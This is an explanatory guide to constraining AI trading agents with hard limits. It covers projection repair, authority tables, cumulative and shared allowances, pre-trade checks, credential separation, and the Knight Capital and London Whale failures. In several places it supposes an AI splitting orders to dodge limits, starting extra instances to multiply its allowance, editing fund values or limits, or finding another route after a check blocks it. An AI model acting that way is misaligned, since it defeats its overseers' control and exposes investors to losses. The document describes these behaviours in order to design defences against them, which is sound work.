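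Clipping is quicker. The program lowers each oversized weight to its cap, but it then needs a rule for the money left over. Suppose an AI proposes 60% in asset A, 30% in B and 10% in C, and no asset may exceed 40%. Clipping A to 40% brings the total down to 80%, leaving 20% of the money unallocated.

Dividing each weight by 0.80 makes them sum to 1 again, but it gives (0.50, 0.375, 0.125), which puts A back above its cap. Clipping and rescaling again gives about (0.44, 0.42, 0.14), where both A and B are too large. Further rounds get closer to (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) without reaching it. A program that clips and rescales once, without checking the result, will send out a portfolio that breaks the limit.

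### Projection, step by step

Projection replaces the draft with the nearest portfolio in the feasible set. If p₁ to pₙ are the proposed weights, the program looks for the permitted weights w₁ to wₙ that minimise

(w₁ − p₁)² + (w₂ − p₂)² + … + (wₙ − pₙ)².

The square root of that sum is the correction distance, which is zero if the draft already complies.

When the only rules are a cap c and a requirement to invest all the money, the answer has a simple form:

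wᵢ = min(c, max(0, pᵢ + t)).

The program adds the same number t to every weight, cuts off anything above the cap or below zero, and adjusts t until the weights sum to 1. In the example, A stays at 0.40, so B and C have to supply the other 0.60. They start at 0.30 and 0.10, so t is 0.10 and the result is (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). The correction distance is

√(0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = √0.06 ≈ 0.245.

This portfolio complies, but it has twice as much in C as the AI proposed. The increase comes from the caps rather than the formula. A and B are capped at 40% each, so they can't exceed 80% together, and every fully invested portfolio must have at least 20% in C. The only way to hold less of C is to keep some of the portfolio in cash.

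| Response | A | B | C | Cash | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's draft | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | No |
| Clip and rescale once | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% | No |
| Project, fully invested | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | Yes |
| Project, with cash as a fourth asset | 40% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 6.7% | Yes |
| Clip and keep the excess in cash | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | Yes |

Even if the program permits cash, projection spreads the excess equally over B, C and cash. To keep the fund from buying more of any asset than the AI proposed, the program also needs a rule that no weight except cash's may rise above its proposed level, so that all the excess goes into cash.

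That rule reduces both gains and losses. If all three assets gain 10% while cash earns 3%, the portfolio with 20% in cash returns 8.6%, compared with 10% for the fully invested one. If the assets fall by 30% and cash still earns 3%, it loses 23.4% instead of 30%. The cash also creates exposure to the bank that holds it. In a $100 million EU fund, $20 million on deposit with one bank would be at the legal maximum.

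In a broad portfolio, projection changes each of the other holdings much less. Take the earlier $100 million fund with 18% in one company and 1% in each of 82 others. A 10% cap frees $8 million, and projection spreads it over the 82 companies at about $98,000 each. But if the program may choose from an index of 500 companies, the formula spreads the money equally over the other 499. The fund would then buy about $16,000 of each, including 417 that the AI had left out, perhaps for good reason. Restricting the projection to companies in the draft prevents this.

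Correction distance also ignores differences between assets. Moving 5% of a portfolio from one government bond fund to another gives the same distance as moving it into emerging-market shares. If the AI supplies return forecasts, the fund can instead rerun its optimiser with the caps as hard constraints. Suppose the AI forecasts returns of 12% for A, 8% for B and 2% for C, and cash pays 3%. The portfolio with the highest forecast return under the cap is then 40% A, 40% B and 20% cash. It holds none of C, whereas projection doubled the holding in C.

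Whichever repair the program uses, nobody has recommended the resulting portfolio. The AI argued in its memo for 60% in A, and its reasoning may not support 40% in each of A and B. This hardly matters if the correction is small, but after a large one the fund should return the draft for revision instead of automatically trading the repaired version.

### When no portfolio qualifies

Limits that look sensible one at a time can be impossible to satisfy together. If a fund can't hold cash and must put no more than 30% of its money in each of three assets, it can invest at most 90%, so no portfolio meets both limits. In general, n assets capped at a fraction c each can't make up a full portfolio if n × c is below 1.

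Conflicts between limits are harder to spot when a portfolio has more kinds of limit. Bek and colleagues set up 144 optimisation problems, and 48 of them had no solution. All 48 came from the strictest set of rules, which capped holdings at 7.7% per company and 15% per sector. Those rules also restricted how much the portfolio could trade and how far it could deviate from its benchmark, and required it to be neutral to three market-wide factors. A fund can run this kind of test when it writes its mandate, before any money is at risk.

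The program still needs a rule for what to do if no portfolio meets the limits later, for instance because volatility has risen. It could loosen the limits in steps until one qualifies, such as by raising a 15% volatility ceiling to 20% and then to 30%. That would keep the system running, but a limit that loosens automatically when no portfolio meets it isn't a hard limit, and it would be most likely to loosen when markets are turbulent. Switching to a fixed defensive portfolio would be stricter, if the risk function approved that portfolio beforehand.

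The simplest alternative is to make no new trades and alert the risk function. That leaves the fund in breach if its portfolio is already over a limit, so the program should still allow sales that reduce the excess.

Even when the feasible set isn't empty, the solver, which is the program that carries out the projection, may run out of time or return an answer that is very slightly wrong. Kukreja and colleagues therefore aimed just inside the caps, for example at 24.8% for a 25% cap. If the portfolio's HHI was still marginally too high, they solved the problem again with a tighter ceiling, and as a last resort moved a tiny amount from the largest holding into a low-cost, diversifying fund. The projection took about 0.06 seconds on average, so a second attempt adds little delay.

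After any repair, separate code should test the final portfolio against the original limits. A solver can report success even if the problem it was given used an outdated cap or left out a company. If the portfolio fails this test, the system should not place any trades.

### Keeping the draft as well as the result

If a fund records only the portfolios it traded, its AI will appear to comply perfectly, however often the program had to correct it. The log therefore needs to include the AI's original draft, the version of the limits, the prices and classifications the program used, the result of each test, the response and the final portfolio. An auditor can then rerun the decision and should get the same answer.

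Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi (2026), in *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, describe a trading system with a gate that changes only non-compliant proposals. The system records the proposed and executed weights and flags each intervention. In tests on nine American sector funds, the trading program alone broke its loss limit on 4.05% of days. With the gate, it never did, and its annual return fell from 12.7% to 11.7%. However, a language model's reading of the news helps to set how severe a loss the gate must allow for, so the gate could let a riskier portfolio through if the model underestimates the risk.

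The log also helps the fund notice when its AI's behavior changes. If the average correction distance rises from 0.02 to 0.10 after a software update, the new version is proposing portfolios further outside the mandate, even though every executed portfolio still complies.

### How repair worked in two experiments

Kukreja and colleagues ran the most direct test of projection. They combined their three investor profiles with eight kinds of bias, such as a fashion for gold or energy shares, and kept 21 of the resulting scenarios for the final test. Three models each answered every scenario in three ways, for a total of 189 drafts. The table combines the models:

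| How the model produced its draft | Drafts that broke a cap |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 51 of 63 (81%) |
| Criticised and corrected its own draft | 42 of 63 (67%) |
| Wrote five drafts, and the program chose the one closest to complying | 34 of 63 (54%) |

Depending on the model, 47.6% to 85.7% of draft portfolios breached the limits. Self-criticism and extra drafts helped, but even the best combination of model and method left nearly half the drafts in breach. After projection, all 189 portfolios complied.

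The median correction distance was 0.066, equivalent to moving about 4.7% of the portfolio from one fund to another. Kukreja and colleagues take this as a sign that projection usually preserves the substance of the model's proposal. But the median includes the 62 drafts that needed no correction, so the typical correction was larger. Corrections were often close to zero for aggressive investors but ranged from roughly 0.22 to 0.46 for conservative ones.

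One draft for a conservative investor put everything into a single broad bond fund. The 25% cap alone would require a correction of at least 0.77, which replaces three-quarters of the portfolio. The original fund may have been a reasonable choice for this investor, and the corrected portfolio could be riskier as long as it stayed below the volatility ceiling. Projection enforced the limits as written but may have made the portfolio worse for the client.

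The evidence is also limited because the 189 drafts come from only 21 scenarios. For any one model and method, 21 passes out of 21 are statistically compatible with a true pass rate as low as 84.5%. This uncertainty matters less than it would for a model's behaviour, because the mathematics guarantees a compliant answer whenever one exists and the solver works. The researchers invented the caps, and the models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B) are small or fairly old. The study also left out expected returns, trading costs and taxes, so it did not test whether the portfolios were good investments.

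Cai, Guo and colleagues got a very different result when five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, proposed 90 portfolios under the balanced preset. All 90 met both the 10% cap and the maximum of 20 companies before any repair. In 24 of them, the largest holding was exactly 10%.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can follow a 10% cap by writing no number above 10, but it has to do a calculation to meet a volatility or HHI ceiling. Kukreja and colleagues also pushed their models towards lopsided portfolios, but Cai, Guo and colleagues did not. All 90 proposals were for a single decision date, so they are weak evidence of how the models would behave in a crash or under a tighter mandate.

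Even so, the code had to reduce at least one holding in 37 of the 90 portfolios. Two of the weaker models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini, produced 33 of those 37. The limits the code enforced included caps on each holding based on how easily the fund could trade the shares, and the models couldn't see those caps directly. Showing the AI more of the fund's limits should reduce corrections, but some figures change between the draft and the order.

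*OpenPM* calls its repair a projection, but it differs somewhat from the projection described above. The code keeps only the largest holdings up to the permitted number, clips them, and scales the portfolio to meet its limits on cash and trading. One reason to work this way is that the standard projection method requires any mixture of two permitted portfolios to be permitted too, and a limit on the number of companies breaks that requirement. For example, two portfolios of 20 companies each can comply with the limit while an equal mixture of them, with as many as 40 companies, does not. Clipping in stages is quick and easy to audit, but it may not find the nearest permitted portfolio.

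A portfolio held almost entirely in cash can also satisfy every cap on company holdings, but it does nothing that its investors are paying for. Cai, Guo and colleagues left a sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, out of their results because it kept nearly everything in cash whatever the evidence.

### Training the limits into the model

Repairing portfolios would matter less if the AI proposed compliant ones from the start. Yıldız and colleagues tried to do this by training a reinforcement-learning program to follow a mandate. The program divides money among ten funds, and a separate statistical model classifies each day as a rising market, a falling market or a crisis. Each class has its own limits on concentration, shares, bonds and commodities.

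For each limit, the training method calculates the slack, which is how far the portfolio is inside the limit. If shares may not exceed 30% in a crisis and the portfolio holds 38%, the slack is −8 percentage points. A smooth curve converts the slack into a score between 0 and 1. A portfolio at least two points inside the limit scores 1, one exactly on the limit scores about 0.68, and one eight points outside it scores about 0.02. Multiplying the scores for all the limits gives an estimate of how safe the portfolio is.

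The program varies its choices at random while it learns, so the method samples eight possible portfolios at each step and averages their safety estimates. If that average is P, training minimises

trading loss − λ × log P,

where "trading loss" is the ordinary training objective and λ sets how much safety counts. When P is 1, the extra term is zero, and it grows without limit as P approaches zero. Because the curve is smooth, training can work out which small changes to the weights would make the portfolio safer. A simple yes-or-no test can't provide that information.

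Yıldız and colleagues trained each version five times on data up to 2020 and tested it on January 2021 to May 2026, with nothing correcting its choices. They also tested some simpler portfolios:

| Method | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for return only | 96–98% | 98–100% | 92–116% |
| Penalty subtracted from the reward | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
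| Safety term added to training | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% |
| Equal weights in all ten funds | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% |
| Simple rule, enforced every day | 0% | 0% | 58.1% |

The safety term worked much better than the penalty, but a 4.8% breach rate still puts the portfolio outside the mandate on about 12 trading days a year. Training lowered the chance of a breach, but nothing stopped the breaches that remained. Giving safety more weight didn't help, as the rate levelled off at around 5%. The safety term is added to the term for trading results, so the program can still accept some risk of a breach in exchange for better results.

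The 4.8% is less impressive than the comparison with 96–98% suggests. The program broke the mandate on a quarter of crisis days, always by holding too much in shares, which is the risk the crisis limits exist to reduce. Delay in recognising a crisis accounted for about a third of these breaches. The equal-weight portfolio, which involved no training, was in breach on only 7.2% of days, because it happens to satisfy the limits in both rising and falling markets.

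The enforced rule starts from equal weights each day and moves them inside whichever limits apply. It had no breaches and earned a higher return than the program with the safety term, both before and after adjusting for risk. This is one test period with no trading costs, so it doesn't show that simple rules usually earn more. The count of zero breaches also depends on the market labels. If the statistical model labels a crisis three days late, the rule will enforce the wrong limits for those three days.

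In a variation where the limits for the three market types overlapped almost completely, the trained program had no breaches on any test day because it settled on nearly the same portfolio in every market. This still isn't enforcement, because a market unlike the test period could produce a breach and no check would block it.

Yıldız and colleagues call a check at the time of trading "non-negotiable" in production. They see training as a way to make the check's corrections smaller, so that the fund buys a portfolio closer to the one the program chose. Using both is sensible, as long as the fund never treats a good record in training as a reason to remove the check.

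## Authority bounds: what the AI may do without approval

Some trades should need a person's approval even if they leave every holding within its limit. Suppose the $100 million fund has 4% in a company and its AI proposes buying another $3 million of the shares. The holding would rise to 7%, well below the 10% cap, but the investors may still want a person to review a purchase of that size first.

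An authority bound restricts which actions a given person or AI may take without someone else's approval, while an exposure limit restricts the state of the portfolio, regardless of who caused it. Unlike an exposure check, a test of an authority bound requires the identity of the order's sender and a record of that sender's other recent actions.

Suppose the AI may place orders of up to $500,000 by itself. An order can then pass or fail each test separately:

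| Proposed purchase | Exposure limit | AI's authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 of a company at 4% of the fund | Passes | Passes | The AI places the order |
| $3 million of a company at 4% | Passes | Fails | The manager decides |
| $400,000 of a company at 9.8% | Fails | Passes | The check blocks the order |
| $18 million of a new company | Fails | Fails | The check blocks the order |

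The $3 million order can go ahead once the manager approves it, because it lacked only permission. The manager can't authorize the $400,000 order that would take a holding to 10.2%, because the concentration cap applies to managers too. If the software shows the same "approval required" message for both orders, the manager may approve a breach of the cap by mistake.

Exposure limits alone leave an AI a great deal of freedom. It could sell the whole portfolio on Monday and buy a completely different one on Tuesday while keeping every weight within its cap on both days. If trading costs 0.2% of the amount traded, these trades would cost the fund $400,000.

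### What a bound can restrict

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) already requires investment firms to set limits on a trading algorithm before deploying it. The limits cover the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions its strategy builds up, and the number of trading venues it uses. The preamble calls for "cautious" limits and closer monitoring during deployment, which suits a new AI agent because it has no record with real money.

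Order size is the simplest thing to restrict, but an order's value doesn't always indicate how much the fund could lose. Suppose the AI sells options for $2 per share that let the buyer purchase 100,000 shares from the fund at $100 each. The order is worth only $200,000, but if the shares rise to $150 and the fund doesn't own any, it loses $4.8 million.

A bound on size also needs bounds on instruments and borrowing. If the AI can only buy ordinary shares with the fund's own cash, the fund can't lose more than it paid. Short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) has no such limit on losses, because a share price can rise indefinitely.

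An authority bound on counterparties restricts which brokers and banks the AI may deal with. The fund's counterparty limit alone wouldn't stop the AI from opening a small account at a bank that nobody has vetted.

These bounds mean little if the AI can change them, so it must not be able to alter the limits, their data or its own software. The EU regulation requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. For every material change to the software, the firm must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

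ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) warns that minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting after changes to risk thresholds, data feeds or machine-learning components. The experimental agent described earlier rewrote its own prompt every five trading days, which would produce about 50 versions a year.

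People can also loosen a bound gradually. The CFA Institute post describes firms that widen an AI's parameters to reduce interruptions and never tighten them again. It recommends that no single team be able to increase an AI's autonomy quietly.

### An authority table for the $100 million fund

An authority table lists each type of action and who may approve it. The figures below are illustrative, and every action must also satisfy the exposure limits.

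| Action | AI alone | Portfolio manager | Investment committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order in a listed share | Up to $500,000 | Up to $5 million | Above $5 million |
| All AI orders in any 24 hours | Up to $2 million | Up to $10 million | Above $10 million |
| All AI orders in any 30 days | Up to $10 million | Up to $40 million | Above $40 million |
| Instruments | Shares and ETFs on an approved list | Other listed shares | Derivatives and unlisted assets |
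| Counterparties | Two named brokers | The same two brokers | Any new broker or bank |
| Borrowing and short selling | Never | Never | Only within the mandate |
| Cancelling the AI's unfilled orders | Always | Always | Always |
| Changing a limit, a label or this table | Never | Never | If the risk function proposes it |

The 24-hour total should depend partly on how soon a person would notice a mistake. If the risk function reviews the AI's trades every morning, the AI can put at most $2 million into bad purchases before anyone looks, so the fund could lose at most 2% on them. With a weekly review, the AI could spend the full $10 million before anyone looks. A fund that wants to raise the total can either accept a larger possible loss or review the trades more often.

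The totals add purchases and sales together instead of subtracting one from the other. Otherwise, an AI could buy and sell $50 million of shares in a day without using any of its allowance. Sales can also be risky, because they can remove a holding that balanced another risk, and a large sale can push the price down before it is complete.

Cancelling an order is one of the few actions an AI can safely take without approval, but there are exceptions. If the AI cancels the sale half of a paired trade after the purchase has gone through, the fund ends up with more shares than planned.

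### Adding up orders, accounts and agents

A bound on each order gives little protection without a bound on the total. If the AI may spend 0.5% of the fund per order, it can spend 20% in 40 orders, which takes 40 minutes at one order a minute.

If the AI bought into only one company, starting with no holding, the 10% issuer cap would stop it after 20 orders of $500,000. But it could put $5 million into each of four chip makers without breaching the issuer cap or a 30% sector cap, and so invest a fifth of the fund without anyone's approval. Under the authority table, the AI could place four $500,000 orders but would need the manager's approval for the fifth.

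The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives a more extreme example. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. After two minutes it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total. Each order is worth only $6,000, so no sensible limit on order size would stop any of them.

To enforce a cumulative bound, the check adds up three amounts:

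new order + orders filled in the period + orders sent but not yet filled ≤ allowance for the period.

The allowance has to count unfilled orders, because otherwise the AI could send any number of them before the first one filled. The check also has to deduct each order from the allowance before releasing it. Suppose two copies of the AI have together used $1.6 million of a $2 million allowance, and each proposes another $400,000 at the same time. If the check tests both orders before updating the total, both pass and the total reaches $2.4 million. Deducting the first order before testing the second prevents this, because the second then has to wait.

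An order without a price limit creates a smaller gap. An order for 10,000 shares trading at $49.90 is valued at $499,000, but costs $520,000 if the fund pays $52 a share. The check should require a maximum price for each purchase and use it to calculate the order's value.

An allowance that resets at midnight lets the AI spend $2 million just before the market closes and another $2 million when it opens the next morning. A rolling 24-hour period prevents that, but the AI could still spend $20 million over ten trading days. The CFA Institute post describes a portfolio that gradually becomes too concentrated in this way, although no single trade breaches a limit. The limit on the 30-day total slows the build-up enough for the committee to notice it.

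Supervisors have similar concerns. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, ESMA's briefing calls for cumulative checks so that firms can't get around a limit by splitting an order. The briefing isn't binding, but national supervisors are likely to follow it. In the US, *Market Access Rule*, a summary of findings by the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, mentions firms with unreasonable daily limits for their customers. A $90 million daily limit for the example fund's AI would be too high to ever stop an order.

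Limits must also apply to all agents combined. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article on liability, points out that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models. If each instance had its own $2 million allowance, an agent could raise its authority to $20 million by starting nine more. The fund should therefore have a single allowance shared by all agents and sub-agents.

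If the fund has accounts with three brokers and each enforces a $2 million limit, the AI can spend $6 million in total. No broker can see the orders sent to the other two, so only the fund can check the total. Fortune (2026) describes a similar problem in online shopping, where an agent's purchase passes through several companies and each can verify only the part it sees.

Cumulative bounds slow down large rebalancing trades. After a sharp fall in the market, the AI might need to trade $15 million of shares to return the fund to its agreed allocation. At $2 million a day, this would take eight trading days and would also reach the 30-day limit. It would be better for the AI to submit all the trades for one approval, under the committee's rules for trades above $10 million. If the request were split into 30 orders, people would have less reason to read each one.

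### Where the check has to sit

Before 2011, some American brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, bypassing the broker's filters. The industry called this "naked" access. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. An AI that can send orders directly to a broker, with a prompt telling it to respect the limits, is in much the same position as those customers.

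The SEC banned naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop any order that exceeds preset credit or capital thresholds before it reaches the market. Only authorised people may have access to the trading systems. The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", although it may allocate some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to apply them. FINRA has criticised firms that let a trading venue set their thresholds.

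In the EU, *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*, part of the 2017 regulation, requires investment firms to have:

- price collars
- maximum order values
- maximum order volumes
- limits on the number of messages sent to a trading venue

The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to run their own second layer of checks on the price, value and volume of each order.

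An AI that only drafts orders can still fall under EU rules on algorithmic trading. According to ESMA's briefing, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determined an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a person approves each order. A program that only tells a trader about an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as no algorithm executes the trade.

Neither set of rules enforces the fund's own authority table. The American rule mainly protects the broker and the wider market. If a broker is willing to give the fund $50 million of credit, an $18 million order may pass all the broker's checks, and an exchange may consider that size normal for a large company. Neither the broker nor the exchange knows that the fund has a 10% cap or that its AI may spend only $500,000 at a time, so the fund has to check the order against these limits itself before sending it to the broker.

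### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, had limits that were not connected to its orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. The case did not involve AI.

Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent the market a series of smaller ones until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades elsewhere in the program without retesting the old function.

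In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with that setting and switched on the old function on the eighth server, which sent out small orders continuously because the function could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete.

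Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would probably not have stopped them. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and a short position of $3.15 billion, and it lost over $460 million.

The Knight account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped new orders once the account exceeded it. Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but these didn't count orders that had been sent and not yet filled. The main risk screen showed positions only after the trades had happened. It didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

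Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly work out where they came from. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. While the router was still trading, technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

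Knight had working controls in the systems that handled orders before they reached the router, but the fault occurred after orders had passed through those systems. The SEC concluded that Knight needed a control immediately before orders left for the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It also found that Knight should have linked a firm-wide position limit to its order systems. Citigroup's London desk had a similar gap ten years later, with no hard block on a whole basket.

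A fund that uses an AI can have the same problem if it checks the AI's order and then passes it to an algorithm that splits it into small trades. The fund also needs to check what that algorithm sends out. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the EU's required controls include throttles on repeated execution, which target the kind of failure Knight had by stopping an algorithm after it has repeated a trade a set number of times.

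Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to connect their limits to their orders.

### Keeping the AI away from the keys

Unlike Knight's router, which simply repeated an error, a language model can look for another way to complete its task after a check blocks it. The fund therefore has to make sure that the model can't complete a blocked task another way.

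Only the check should hold the credential for the fund's brokerage account, such as a password or access key, that proves to the broker that a user may place orders. If the AI holds it, the AI can send orders without going through the check. With the credential held by the check, the AI submits each proposed order to the check, which tests it and sends it to the broker if it passes.

Other routes around the check are easy to overlook. The AI might have access to a computer where the manager is logged in to the broker's website, or to an email account from which the broker accepts instructions. It might be able to run code on the server that stores the broker's key. The fund can close several of these routes at once by asking its brokers to accept orders only from the check, with a separate emergency procedure for staff.

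The AI also needs its own identity. If it uses the portfolio manager's login, the check can't determine whether the $500,000 or the $5 million limit applies. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to identify which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It also requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unfilled orders. The AI shouldn't be able to disable that function or turn itself back on after the function is used. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already happened, so a kill switch can't replace a cumulative bound.

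The AI can be allowed to read the limits, but not to change them or the data used to apply them. If it could edit the fund's recorded value, it could double the holding permitted under the 10% cap by doubling that value.

Companies that handle crypto-assets have taken the separation of keys further. A feature article hosted by the software vendor SmartStream (2026) describes splitting a private key mathematically among several parties, so that an agent can help start a transaction but cannot sign it alone. This protects the fund only if the other parties check the transaction against the limits before they sign.

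Researchers at TrueAI have proposed a layer between a trading agent and the exchange that enforces budgets and waiting periods. BeInCrypto reports that, in a replay of four months of crypto trading, the layer reduced the portfolio's largest fall in value by 93.1% and losses from actions outside the agent's remit by about 97%. A layer that blocked every trade would reduce both by 100%, so these figures mean little unless we also know what returns the agent gave up. The design is sound, but a replay can't test whether an agent would find a way around it.

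Financial markets are a relatively good place to enforce this kind of separation. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, notes that financial activity passes through a small number of institutions that can observe and block transactions. An AI can write an investment memo without involving any of these institutions, but to buy listed shares it needs an account with one that will accept its order.

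A fund can test the separation by having staff log in with the AI's permissions and try to send a small order to the broker, raise a limit and change a sector label. All three attempts should fail. Staff should repeat the test after every software update, because an update can restore a removed permission.

### How far the AI resembles an employee

Investment firms have long given staff authority in stages. A new trader may start with a small limit and get a larger one after a good year, while the risk function monitors both. An authority table for an AI borrows this arrangement and the idea that whoever uses a limit shouldn't set it. The EU regulation requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading.

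Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, helps explain why written instructions aren't enough. An agent has actual authority to do what its principal (the person or firm it acts for) has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe it may do. If a fund tells a trader to spend no more than $500,000 but lets its broker believe the limit is $5 million, the fund may have to honour a $3 million trade.

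Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, draw a related distinction between an AI agent's access to a system and its authority to use it. They recommend backing up written instructions with technical permissions, approval gates and monitoring. They also suggest testing whether an agent waits for human approval and resists attempts to expand its authority. For a fund, the safest course is to match access to authority, so that an AI authorized to spend $2 million a day has no means of spending more.

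American law doesn't treat an AI as a person, so it can't be an agent in the full legal sense. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, observes that AI systems can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do. A court has to attribute the AI's actions to a person or a company, even if nobody anticipated them. Similarly, ESMA holds an investment firm fully responsible for complying with the rules when it uses an algorithm bought from an outside supplier.

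Congress may eventually define the relationship more clearly. According to Fortune, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 describes a type of AI agent whose authority to act for a user is transparent, documented, limited and revocable. Such agents would generally have to keep real-time records of their actions. The bill is only a proposal, but these are sensible properties for an authority table too.

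An AI differs from an employee in several ways that affect how a fund should set its bounds. An employee who exceeds a limit can lose a job, a licence or a bonus, and may be sued. A fund can restrict, retrain or switch off an AI, but these measures do not compensate investors, and it is unclear whether the prospect of them deters the AI at all. Human traders sometimes exceed their limits despite the penalties they face, so a fund has even less reason to rely on penalties to restrain an AI.

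Most traders with a $500,000 limit would also understand that splitting a $3 million order into six breaks the spirit of the rule, and colleagues might notice if they tried. An AI may treat six orders as an acceptable way to complete its task, and it can place them all before anyone has looked at the first. Although a fund can leave some of this to a human trader's common sense, it has to build a limit on the combined size of an AI's orders into the software.

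A good record is also weaker evidence about an AI than about an employee. Someone who has traded carefully for a year will probably still trade carefully next month. An AI's supplier can replace the underlying model overnight, and the new version may handle limits differently even if its name hasn't changed. A fund that raises its AI's authority after a year of good results should tie the increase to the version that produced those results, and return to the lower limits when the model changes.

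## Exceptions, overrides and human approval

Suppose the pre-trade check has blocked the $18 million purchase, but the portfolio manager still believes the AI's memo. The fund can refuse the order, override the check for this order alone, raise the cap, or change how it measures exposure. An override leaves a visible exception in the log, but raising the cap or changing the measurement can let the same trade through with no sign of an exception.

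### Four responses to a blocked order

When someone overrides a 10% concentration cap so that a fund can hold 18% in one company, the log records that the holding exceeds the cap and who allowed it. Orders for other companies must still meet the cap.

If the committee instead raises the cap to 20%, the order passes like any other, and so does a 20% purchase of any company. The AI could then put the whole fund into five companies instead of ten.

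Changing the measure can have the same effect while the limit in the mandate stays at 10%. Suppose the committee decides to count shares in companies with steady prices at half their value, and this company qualifies. The $18 million purchase then counts as 9%.

| Response | Exposure in the log | Cap in the log | Recorded breach? | Most the fund can hold in a similar company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
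| Refuse | 0% | 10% | No | 10% |
| Override once | 18% | 10% | Yes | 10%, without another override |
| Raise the cap | 18% | 20% | No | 20% |
| Halve the measure | 9% | 10% | No | 20% |

If a fund changes how it measures its exposure to a company so that the figure halves, it can hold as much as if it had doubled the cap. The log compares the current measurement with the current cap, so after either change it records no breach, even though the fund could lose just as much if the company failed.

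Some changes are justified, such as when a program counts a holding twice or a committee finds that a cap it set years ago no longer suits the fund. One test of a proposed change is whether the risk function would still want it if it tightened the limit. The fund can also keep calculating exposure the old way for a year and log every trade that only the new version allows. The log would then show the $18 million purchase as 18% against the old cap of 10%.

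### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the bank raised one risk limit and changed a risk measure within a few weeks in early 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, had a London team that traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The team's positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man placing the trades the London Whale.

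In January the office's value at risk (VaR) rose above its $95 million limit. The increase also pushed the whole bank above a separate $125 million limit for four days in a row, and the bank temporarily raised that limit to $140 million.

At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which it had started developing before the breach. Its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million because of the new formula, not because the traders sold anything. If the new model always produced half the old figure, the unchanged $95 million limit allowed positions with a VaR of $190 million under the old model. Over the first quarter, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

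Other measures still showed the growing risk. Between January and April, the office exceeded its limits and warning levels more than 330 times. Managers received the reports but mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. The bank later found that the new model relied on error-prone manual data entry and contained calculation mistakes, and went back to the old model in May. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion.

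The traders' positions caused the loss, and a correct model might not have stopped them, since managers tolerated so many other breaches. But the new model ended the VaR breach when that breach should have forced a decision. A fund should be especially careful about adopting a new risk measure while it is over a limit under the old one.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

At Credit Suisse, limit breaches stayed on record for most of a year while staff negotiated with the client, Archegos. The bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a board committee, describes how this led to a loss of about $5.5 billion.

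Archegos was a family office that invested the wealth of its founder, Bill Hwang. It made large bets on a few companies through swaps with several banks. If the shares fell and Archegos couldn't pay what it owed, the banks bore the loss. Banks protect themselves by asking for margin, a deposit that covers the first part of any loss.

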